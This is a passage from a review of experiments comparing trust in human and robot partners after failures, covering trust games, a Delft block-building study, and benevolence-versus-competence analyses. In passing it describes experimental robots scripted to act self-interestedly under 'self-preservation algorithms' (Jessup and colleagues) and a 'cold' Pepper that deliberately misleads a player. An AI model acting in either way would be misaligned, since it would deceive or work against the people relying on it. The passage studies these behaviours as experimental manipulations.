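In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues then compared all three failures in the laboratory. They recruited 44 people, and the published statistics imply that they analysed 42, or about seven for each combination of partner and failure. Ratings fell after the failures and only partly recovered in the last round. Poor performance lowered ability ratings more than the other failures did. But the changes did not differ significantly between human and robot partners on any of the ratings.

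One result narrowly missed statistical significance. Bankers rated the robot's integrity lower than the person's after poor performance, but higher after a broken promise. This fits the idea that people expect machines to perform well and don't think machines can betray anyone. However, each group had so few people that the result is only suggestive.

The lack of other differences is weak evidence that people judged the partners alike. With about 21 people per partner, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Alarcon and colleagues describe their sample as underpowered and say they were collecting more data.

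Alarcon's project report gives a different result from the laboratory. Overall trustworthiness ratings fell more for the robot than for the person after failures of ability and benevolence, but fell equally for both after failures of integrity. The perfect automation schema predicts the robot's larger drop after ability failures. Its larger drop after benevolence failures is more surprising, because the hypothesis in this 44-person study was that selfishness would damage a person's trustworthiness more than a robot's.

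Alarcon suggests that people use their expectations about machines only when they can see what went wrong. Bankers could watch the runner hit a wall or pick up red boxes, but they got no explanation for a low payment. This would also explain why the first study found no difference. However, Alarcon offered this explanation only after the results were in, and the online study that followed complicates it.

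In that study, overall trust fell more for the person than for the robot, though again the two did not differ after a broken promise. Only the laboratory result fits the conclusion in the report's summary that trust declined more for robots.

The online study also measured the perfect automation schema directly. One part of it is all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. People who scored higher on this saw the robot as less benevolent after a failure. It is odd that a belief about performance should affect ratings of goodwill. Perhaps these people rate a machine lower on everything once they decide it is no good.

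*Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues, 2023), the most recent of these papers, found that participants rated human and robot partners differently on all three qualities. There was a marginal difference in willingness to trust and no difference in behaviour in the game.

| Study | Ratings of person and robot | Trust shown in the game |
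|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues, 2021 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Alarcon and colleagues, 44 people | No significant difference | More money lent to the robot after the failures |
| Alarcon, laboratory | Robot fell further, except after a broken promise | No significant difference |
| Alarcon, online | Person fell further, except after a broken promise | Not given |
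| Alarcon and colleagues, 2023 | Differences on all three qualities | No significant difference |

### Why the results conflict

The same group produced all five results using versions of one game, so the results are not independent. Over the whole project, the group tested 204 people in the laboratory and 953 online. The researchers were still adding people to the 44-person study, so the project report's laboratory result may include some of the same participants. If so, the larger sample showed an effect that the 44-person study was too small to detect.

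The two analyses also used different scores. The 44-person study tested ability, benevolence and integrity ratings separately, while the project report combined them. Combining ratings can make a small, consistent difference easier to detect, but it can also hide large differences that run in opposite directions. If the robot's ratings fall 0.2 points further than the person's on all three, chance variation may hide each gap, but the average varies less and may show it. If the robot's ratings fall 0.6 points further on ability, 0.6 points less on benevolence and by the same amount on integrity, the overall scores fall equally.

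The setting may explain why the laboratory and online results were opposite. In the 44-person study, the robot sat on a desk near the banker, moving and speaking during the game, while the human partner went to another room after a brief introduction, so the robot was in some ways more sociable. Online, people played for about half as much money and had no robot in the room. They may have responded mostly to the words "human" and "robot", or doubted that another person was really playing.

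The studies also differed in their analysis: the laboratory study compared average ratings, while the online study modelled how fast each person's ratings changed. A partner who starts with a higher rating has more room to drop, so the two methods may give different results about which partner was judged more harshly. No one has properly tested any of these explanations. Doing so would require running the same failures in both settings and analysing them in the same way.

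### A wrong instruction in Delft

A recent experiment at Delft University of Technology illustrates how one overall score can mislead. In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), 40 people built three figures out of toy blocks, following spoken instructions from a teammate who sat back to back with them. Half had a human teammate, and the other half worked with Navel, a humanoid robot that used a language model to answer questions.

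The teammate's first set of instructions was correct. In the second round, the teammate left out one block and had the participant lay another flat instead of standing it up. Participants discovered these errors only when they compared the finished figure with the target. The teammate then admitted misreading the figure, and participants filled in a questionnaire about its benevolence, its competence and their willingness to depend on it. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to be more careful. It then gave correct instructions. The human teammates followed the same script as the robot and paused before answering to match its slow responses.

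| Average score | After the correct round | After the mistake | After the apology and another correct round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, person | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall, robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence, person | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence, robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence, person | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence, robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend, person | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
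| Willingness to depend, robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.31 points for the person and only 0.33 for the robot. Guo had predicted the opposite based on the perfect automation schema, and found very strong evidence against the prediction. But the mistake was one of competence, and competence ratings fell by similar amounts, 2.01 points for the person and 1.80 for the robot. The gap in the overall scores came from the other two parts of the questionnaire.

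The robot's benevolence score went up by 1.18 points after it made a mistake. Guo suggests that people treated the error as a failure of skill and became less wary of the robot as they worked with it. The robot also confessed to the mistake before participants filled in the second questionnaire, which may have helped. One participant wrote that the robot "wanted to shoulder the blame". People may expect a human teammate to admit a mistake but be pleasantly surprised when a robot does. Every participant's teammate made a mistake, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the confession from the effect of spending longer with the robot.

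Willingness to depend on the teammate fell by 1.75 points for the person and 0.37 for the robot, leaving both at practically the same level (4.35 and 4.34). People had trusted the robot less to begin with, and its mistake perhaps confirmed doubts they already had. Guo's explanation is similar, that people judge a failure against what they expected beforehand.

The opposite happened in the number-guessing task, where the computer started with more trust than the human and lost it faster. The two results are consistent if the loss of trust depends on how much people expect of the particular machine. People may see a computer that completes number patterns as nearly perfect, but not a slow-talking robot that gives building instructions. In Delft, people initially rated both teammates' competence very high and almost equally, so there was little sign that they expected more skill from the robot.

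The apology and the correct final round brought competence ratings for the robot and the person back to nearly the same level. But people were still less willing to depend on the robot, by about 0.75 points in Guo's statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.35). Seeing the robot as competent again was apparently not enough to close that gap. The third-round scores can't show how much of the recovery came from the apology rather than from getting the figure right.

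Some features of the study probably favoured the human teammates. Guo recruited participants through personal networks, and the teammates were Guo's friends and sister. All the participants were between 18 and 27, and several who worked with the robot complained that it was slow or that they had to repeat themselves. These things could have lowered the robot's starting scores and so made its drop smaller. The scores for the two partners also may not mean the same thing, as the previous section explains.

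The comments suggest that people responded to the mistake differently even where they gave similar ratings. Some teased the human teammate, with remarks such as "Huh how did you even miss that?" Those who worked with the robot were more likely to ask it for an explanation and to wonder whether it understood what had gone wrong. Few people left comments, though, and Guo did not code them formally.

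### Lower ratings, equal loans

Guo measured trust only with questionnaires. The Air Force game also recorded how much bankers lent, which often did not match their ratings. In the project report's laboratory study, bankers rated the robot less trustworthy than the person after two of the failures but lent both about the same amount. In the 44-person study, bankers rated the two alike but lent more to the robot after the failures. The 2023 paper again found a difference in ratings but not in behaviour.

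Alarcon describes a similar result from Xie and colleagues. People in their experiment worked on simulated drone missions with a partner they believed to be either a human or a robot, though the same software controlled both. Participants reported more trust in the supposed human but showed no difference in trusting behaviour.

One possible reason is that bankers decide how much to lend based on how much they expect to get back. A banker may think a robot is clumsier or less kind than a person and still expect the same return from both. In the Air Force game that expectation would be correct, because both partners had returned exactly the same share of the loan. Ratings measure people's opinion of the partner, and people can change that opinion without seeing a reason to change how much they lend.

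A banker may also lend less to punish a selfish partner, which makes more sense when the partner is a person who wants the money. This could explain why loans to the person fell further than loans to the robot in the 44-person study, even though the ratings did not. It can't be the full explanation, since many of Echo's players gave up points to retaliate against a robot.

Loans are also a statistically noisier measure than ratings. Each of the three ratings in the 44-person study combines answers to five or six items, while the behavioural measure is a single loan in each round. Loans vary with how much people like to gamble, whoever the partner is. An experiment can therefore detect a difference in ratings and miss an equally large one in lending, so finding no significant difference in lending does not show that people would rely equally on a person and a robot.

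The loans give only limited evidence about forgiveness, because bankers made the last one before the runner kept its promise again in the fifth round. The game then ended, so only the ratings could show whether trust recovered after that.

Other games provide no evidence that people generally entrust less money to robots. Wu et al. (2016) used a game in which players entrust coins to each other and found that people cooperated with humans and robots at similar rates but came to trust the robots more completely. In an online trust game described in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the most trusted opponent was a robot called jdrx894. Opponents with that name received more trust than those called Michael, so the name, as well as the type of partner, may have affected trust.

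### The same investment with different feelings

*Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), a working paper published in a journal in 2020, compared money and emotions in a simpler game. An investor received $10 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the partner could return any amount. Each of the 387 participants played only once.

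In one condition, the partner was a person. In another, it was a "robot", a computer program without a body, which picked at random from the amounts people had returned after receiving the same sum. In a third, the same kind of robot decided how much to return, but another participant kept the rest. The researchers told the investors how the robot worked, so the investors knew it offered the same odds as a human partner.

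Investors sent nearly the same average amount to a person ($6.01), a robot ($6.11) and a robot with a human beneficiary ($6.18). These amounts only measure trust before the partner has done anything. They also don't show that people treated the robot as a social being, since someone who cared only about the odds would have invested the same in each case.

The emotions that investors reported afterwards differed more between the conditions. Investors were angrier the more money they lost, and this link was stronger with a human partner (a standardised coefficient of .60) than with a robot (.28) or a robot with a beneficiary (.42). Average anger, however, was low in all three conditions and hardly higher for people than for robots. Like anger over a loss, gratitude for a good return depended more on the amount when a person had chosen it.

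Frustration rose as earnings fell in all three conditions, with no significant difference between them. People disliked losing money to a machine too, but they were less likely to get angry about it. This resembles the example in the first section of a person who is annoyed by a broken alarm clock but feels let down by a friend.

When their partner was a person, or a robot playing on another person's behalf, investors who sent less felt guiltier. When the robot played only for itself, guilt was unrelated to the amount sent. People may therefore treat a delivery robot differently if they think of the shopkeeper who depends on it.

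An experiment with the Air Force game appears to contradict the result for anger. In *Investigating the Effect of Trust Manipulations on Affect over Time*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues had 97 people play with a person or a Nao robot called Rufus. Negative feelings rose more after a low return from Rufus than after one from a person (p = .04), the opposite of what the researchers expected. They also fell more steeply once Rufus kept its promise again. Changes in positive feelings did not differ between the two partners.

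The instructions may explain much of this. The experimenter told players that the military was testing robots with self-preservation algorithms and that Rufus "may act self-interested". This gave them a reason to see a low return as Rufus's choice, while Schniter's investors knew their robot was picking at random. The warning might also have made players nervous about lending. Jessup and colleagues measured negative feelings with the words "distressed", "upset", "irritable", "nervous" and "jittery", so a higher score could reflect worry as much as anger.

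Schniter and colleagues suggest that people may stay with an unreliable robot longer than with an unreliable person, because the robot makes them less angry. The bankers who kept lending more to the robot in the 44-person study fit this idea. But that study did not measure anger, and Schniter's investors never had a second chance to invest. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure anger after each failure and then see how much people risk in the next round.

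## Does perceived benevolence add to trust in a robot beyond reliability?

Some bankers in the Air Force game rated a robot as less trustworthy than a person but lent it just as much. If opinions about a robot's character make little difference to what people entrust to it, asking about its benevolence is a poor way to measure trust. Researchers who ask about it usually assume that people can rate a robot's benevolence, that the robot's behaviour can change the rating, and that people will trust a robot more if they see it as benevolent than if they see it as merely reliable.

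People can rate a robot's benevolence, and the participants in Delft did so after every round. Many would rather not when the robot is simple. Several experiments have also changed these ratings, but there is much less evidence that perceived benevolence affects trust when two robots are equally reliable.

### Two meta-analyses

Between people, goodwill does seem to add to trust beyond reliability. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is a meta-analysis that combined results from earlier studies, covering 132 samples of adults in work and other task-focused settings. To keep trust separate from its causes, this analysis excluded questionnaires that mixed trust with opinions about ability, benevolence or integrity.

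| What people reported | Correlation with trust | Weight with the other rows held constant |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's ability | .67 | .39 |
| The other person's benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| The other person's integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Their own general readiness to trust | .27 | .12 |

Suppose two employees are equally trusting by nature and see the same ability and integrity in their manager. If one rates the manager's benevolence one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that this employee's trust will be 0.26 standard deviations higher. The model's weights are smaller than the correlations because employees who rate a manager highly on one quality tend to rate the manager highly on the others. Colquitt and colleagues expected ability and character to count separately because ability determines whether someone can do something, while character determines whether they will.

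*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental results. Trust correlated at .34 with a robot's performance, such as its reliability or rate of false alarms, but only at .03 with its other attributes. In the experiments, performance changed trust by 0.71 standard deviations and the robot's other attributes changed it by 0.47.

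But these attributes were things like how close the robot was to the user, what personality it seemed to have and how human-like it was, so their correlation of .03 with trust is not evidence about benevolence. Hancock and colleagues' search terms included "failure rate", "predictability" and "anthropomorphism". None of the terms they listed concerned goodwill, honesty or intentions, even though they argue in their introduction that people must trust a robotic teammate to protect everyone's interests and welfare.

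The ranking of performance above attributes is also uncertain. Only two of the experiments varied performance, while eight varied attributes. Each of the two correlations comes from five studies. The five performance studies disagreed widely, as chance accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation among their results.

The .67 for a colleague's ability also should not be compared with the .34 for a robot's performance. Colquitt and colleagues mostly related one opinion to another, and people who admire a manager may rate that manager highly on everything. A robot's failure rate, by contrast, is a fact about the robot that its users may misjudge or not notice.

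Later reviews include studies that varied much more than a robot's performance. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an update of the 2011 analysis, found that trust depends on characteristics of the user and the situation as well as those of the robot. The original had found little sign that the user mattered. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) combined 44 estimates of how social cues affect trust in social robots, based on 4,147 people. But social cues are features that suggest things like a gender, a personality or an emotion, and a robot can have all of these without seeming benevolent.

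### A robot that wants the player to lose

In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) directly varied a robot's apparent intentions. They showed people one-minute videos of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, taking part in a shell game. In a shell game, one player hides a small object under one of three shells and shuffles them, and another guesses where it is.

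In the first study, with 155 people, Pepper did the guessing and was right either three times out of four or once out of four. In the second, with 157 people, it advised a human player. The warm version of Pepper expressed sympathy when the player lost the first round, gave correct advice in the next two and cheered each win. The cold version belittled the player after the first round, gave misleading advice in the second and cheered when the player lost again. It acted annoyed when the player ignored its advice in the last round and won.

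Christoforakos and colleagues use "warmth" to mean good intentions towards another person, which is close to benevolence in Mayer's model. They measured anticipated trust in the robot as viewers' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with five statements, including one about having faith that the system will find the best solution. They measured trustworthiness by asking viewers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well the words "trustworthy", "good", "truthful", "unbiased" and "honest" described the robot.

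| Quality varied | Rating | Low | High | Difference in standard deviations | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Anticipated trust | 2.10 | 3.03 | 0.82 | .145 |
| Competence | Trustworthiness | 2.70 | 3.23 | 0.65 | .102 |
| Warmth | Anticipated trust | 2.90 | 3.40 | 0.35 | .032 |
| Warmth | Trustworthiness | 2.22 | 3.37 | 1.28 | .294 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. All four differences are statistically significant.

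Competence had a larger effect than warmth on anticipated trust, but a smaller effect on trustworthiness. Warmth had only a small effect on anticipated trust even though viewers seem to have noticed whether the robot was warm or cold. Their ratings of the warm and cold robots differed by 1.87 points out of 7 in perceived warmth, while their ratings of the skilled and unskilled robots differed by only 1.28 in perceived competence.

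The wording of the questions probably explains much of this pattern. The anticipated-trust items come from the faith part of Madsen and Gregor's scale for computer systems. A skilled robot can score well on a statement about finding the best solution whether or not it cares about anyone. The trustworthiness items, however, included "truthful" and "honest", and viewers had just watched the cold robot mislead someone, so rating it low on those words came close to describing the video. Christoforakos and colleagues removed "well-intentioned" from the trustworthiness items to reduce the overlap with warmth, but the warmth items still included "sincere", which means nearly the same as "honest".

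A more serious problem is that the cold robot also gave bad advice. The researchers made Pepper appear to know the right shell in both versions, so that viewers would not think the cold robot less skilled. But a player who wanted to win could rely only on the warm robot's advice, so even viewers who cared nothing about Pepper's intentions had good reason to prefer the warm robot.

In both studies, half the viewers saw a robot that had a name, spoke in a human-like voice and moved its head or hand. The others saw a nameless robot that displayed its answers on a tablet. These human-like features did not significantly change the effects of competence or warmth, but they also raised ratings of how human-like Pepper seemed only from 1.94 to 2.56 out of 5 in the first study and from 2.22 to 2.66 in the second.

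How human-like individual viewers found Pepper did make a difference, but only to the trustworthiness ratings. The more human-like it seemed, the less closely trustworthiness followed perceived competence (p = .047) and the more closely it followed perceived warmth (p = .032). According to the published coefficients, each extra point of perceived warmth went with 0.34 more points of trustworthiness among viewers who rated Pepper's human-likeness 1 out of 5, and 0.58 more among those who rated it 5. People may judge a machine mainly by its skill until it seems like a person, and then pay more attention to its intentions. But both results are exploratory and only just significant.

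### Holding competence constant

Viewers rated both Pepper's warmth and its competence, so the published correlations allow a rough test of whether warmth adds to trust when competence stays the same. With two predictors, the weight of warmth is

weight = (r(T,W) − r(T,C) × r(W,C)) / (1 − r(W,C)²)

where T is trust, W is perceived warmth, C is perceived competence and r is the correlation between two of them. When Pepper advised the player, anticipated trust correlated at .33 with warmth and .48 with competence, and warmth and competence correlated at .41. The weight of warmth is therefore (.33 − .48 × .41) / (1 − .41²), or .16. The same calculation gives the other weights.

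| What Pepper did | Rating | Weight of competence | Weight of warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed | Anticipated trust | .43 | −.05 |
| Guessed | Trustworthiness | .60 | .19 |
| Advised a player | Anticipated trust | .41 | .16 |
| Advised a player | Trustworthiness | .22 | .65 |

Warmth added nothing to anticipated trust when Pepper only guessed, and a little when it gave advice. This makes sense, because a robot that guesses for itself has nobody to help or betray, but an adviser does. With 157 people, however, the 95 per cent margin of error for the .16 is about .15 either way. The true weight could be almost zero, or it could be larger than the .26 that Colquitt and colleagues found for benevolence between people. (Even that comparison is loose, since warmth here includes sincerity, which they would have counted partly as integrity.)

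The weights also don't show that perceived goodwill caused the trust. The same people gave all the ratings within a few minutes, and some may have first decided whether they trusted the robot and then described its character to match. Perceived competence also differs from reliability. A viewer might think the cold robot is very good at spotting the right shell and still expect its advice to be wrong, so holding competence constant does not make the two robots equally reliable.

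### When performance trust and moral trust move separately

In 2019, Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested whether opinions about a robot's performance and character can change separately. If they always rose and fell together, researchers could not tell whether character adds to trust. They analysed answers from 759 people who had read about a robot in one of four jobs, such as choosing airport travellers for pat-down searches. Participants rated the robot on 16 words from an early version of the researchers' trust questionnaire, read how it behaved a month later, and rated it again.

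Each participant read that the robot had become either more or less reliable, capable, ethical or sincere. A robot that had completed its task 7 times out of 10 might now complete it all 10 times or only 4. One that had followed most of the airport's procedures might now follow them all or disregard them.

Participants' ratings on the four groups of words, including those for reliability, also changed when they read about qualities other than the one being rated. But ratings for "reliable" and "capable" words changed together, as did those for "ethical" and "sincere" words, and an analysis of the changes found one component for each pair. Ullman and Malle call this partial support for separate kinds of trust, and say the two components are notably similar.

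Some of the overlap may come from the stories, because a robot that starts to disregard procedures becomes less predictable as well as less ethical. The changes in capability and sincerity explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in any rating. This version of the questionnaire had no words about benevolence, so the study tested responses to a robot's principles and honesty, not its kindness.

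Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025), in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found a similar division in a laboratory study of people working with a robot. Failures of integrity lowered moral trust more, while failures of competence affected performance trust. The robot then apologised, denied the failure or offered compensation. After both kinds of failure, denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. Generally trusting people were more receptive to apologies. These results are better evidence than reactions to written stories, but they too concern integrity rather than goodwill.

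*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) measured benevolence. Its 38 participants played a game in which every click inflates a balloon and earns one cent, but players lose the money for a balloon if it bursts. A Nao robot urged them to keep pumping. In their first session with the robot, it invited some participants to shake hands, give it a high five or touch its head, while others held it on their laps or did not touch it. Everyone eventually played under all these conditions and also without the robot, but they rated the robot only before the game and after that first session.

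| Average rating, before → after | Gentle touch | Robot on lap | No touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4.9 → 4.4 | 5.1 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| Competent | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.3 |
| Benevolent | 3.0 → 4.8 | 3.5 → 4.0 | 3.4 → 4.0 |

Across all 38 participants, ratings of the robot's benevolence rose significantly, and ratings of its reliability and competence fell significantly. Participants apparently came to see the robot as friendly but not as a good adviser, which is reasonable, since it kept urging them to take more risk. Ratings of its ethics and transparency hardly changed, so much of the rise in benevolence doesn't show in an overall score for moral trust.

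Ren and Belpaeme's ratings don't establish their conclusion that touch influences trust. Each group had only about 13 people, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly after the session. Benevolence ratings rose the most in the gentle-touch group, but they also started lowest there, and they rose among people who never touched the robot too. Getting to know a friendly robot may have been enough to raise the ratings, as it may have been in Delft.

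Participants took more risk when they touched the robot. They averaged 62 pumps per unburst balloon with gentle touch and 61 with the robot on their laps, compared with 56 without touch and 55 without the robot. This difference does not establish that they followed the robot's advice because it seemed kind. The two touch groups took almost equal risk, although perceived benevolence rose by 1.8 points with gentle touch and by only 0.5 with the robot on the lap.

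*Trust Interplay* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2025) tested whether skill alone can make people trust a robot emotionally. Thirty students solved 12 visual puzzles next to a robot that looked like a desk lamp. For ten students, the robot also answered the puzzles and got them all right. For another ten it got eight wrong, and for the remaining ten it gave no answers. The students then rated their cognitive trust in the robot and their affective trust, which Manor and colleagues associate with closeness and emotional support.

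The robot's skill affected cognitive trust (p = .01) but had no significant effect on affective trust (p = .61). Seven of the ten students with the skilled robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one student with the unskilled robot and two whose robot gave no answers. Only one of the 30 students said they would trust the robot to be there for them when they needed support.

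Manor and colleagues consider it unlikely that affective trust was too low to show an effect, because the same robot had raised it in an earlier study by behaving attentively. Low scores leave room for a skilled robot to raise them, but not much for an unskilled one to lower them. However, an experiment with ten people per group can easily miss a modest effect. Manor and colleagues also point to the small effect size of .004, but their published test statistic (F = 0.5, with 2 and 27 degrees of freedom) implies about .036, nine times as much. That is slightly more than the effect of Pepper's warmth on anticipated trust, which was significant in a study of 157 people.

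The paper also cites two studies in which a robot's attentive or empathetic behaviour raised both kinds of trust. In one of them, participants said that an attentive robot also seemed competent. People may therefore think better of a robot's skill when it seems kind, even if skill does not make it seem kind.

### Equal reliability, different motives

These experiments show that people's opinions of a robot's character can change, sometimes in the opposite direction from their opinions of its performance. Most of the experiments don't show whether such a change affects what people are willing to risk, because they measure moral trust as a set of opinions about character.

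In the Delft experiment, willingness to depend on the teammate fell much less for the robot than for the person after the mistake. The robot's apparent goodwill may have limited the drop, but people were also less willing to depend on the robot before the mistake.

Controlling for perceived competence can hide part of the effect of benevolence on trust. An attentive robot may seem more competent, and people may trust it more as a result. An analysis that compares only people who rate the robot's competence equally leaves out this increase in trust, even though the robot's attentiveness caused it.

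A study could also overstate the effect of perceived benevolence on trust. In the search mission that Gurney and colleagues studied, people who did better rated the robot as more benevolent. If doing well makes people both trust a robot and see it as benevolent, perceived benevolence will be correlated with trust even if it has no effect of its own.

Researchers could avoid both problems by keeping the robot's record the same and varying only its motive. The Air Force game came close to this, since bankers lost the same amount whether the runner was clumsy or selfish, but the runners differed in skill as well as goodwill.

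Suppose a robot in a shop recommends ten household appliances and eight turn out to be good choices. All participants see the same recommendations and the same two mistakes. Half learn beforehand that the robot is programmed to find the best deal for the customer, and the other half learn that it is programmed to earn the most for the shop. If the first group trusts the robot more, the robot's record cannot explain the difference.

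Varying whom a robot's mistakes favour would not be enough to separate benevolence from reliability, because it also changes how predictable the mistakes are. A robot whose bad recommendations always benefit the shop is easier to predict than one that makes mistakes at random. Careful customers could ignore its recommendations whenever the shop stood to gain, and might do better with it than with a benevolent robot whose mistakes are random.

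The task entrusted to the robot also matters. When it recommends an eleventh appliance, customers may need only its record of eight good choices out of ten, whatever its motives. Goodwill should matter more in situations the record does not cover, where Rempel and colleagues thought people need faith in a partner. Customers might take either robot's advice about a kettle but hesitate to give their credit card to the robot that works for the shop and let it choose what to buy.
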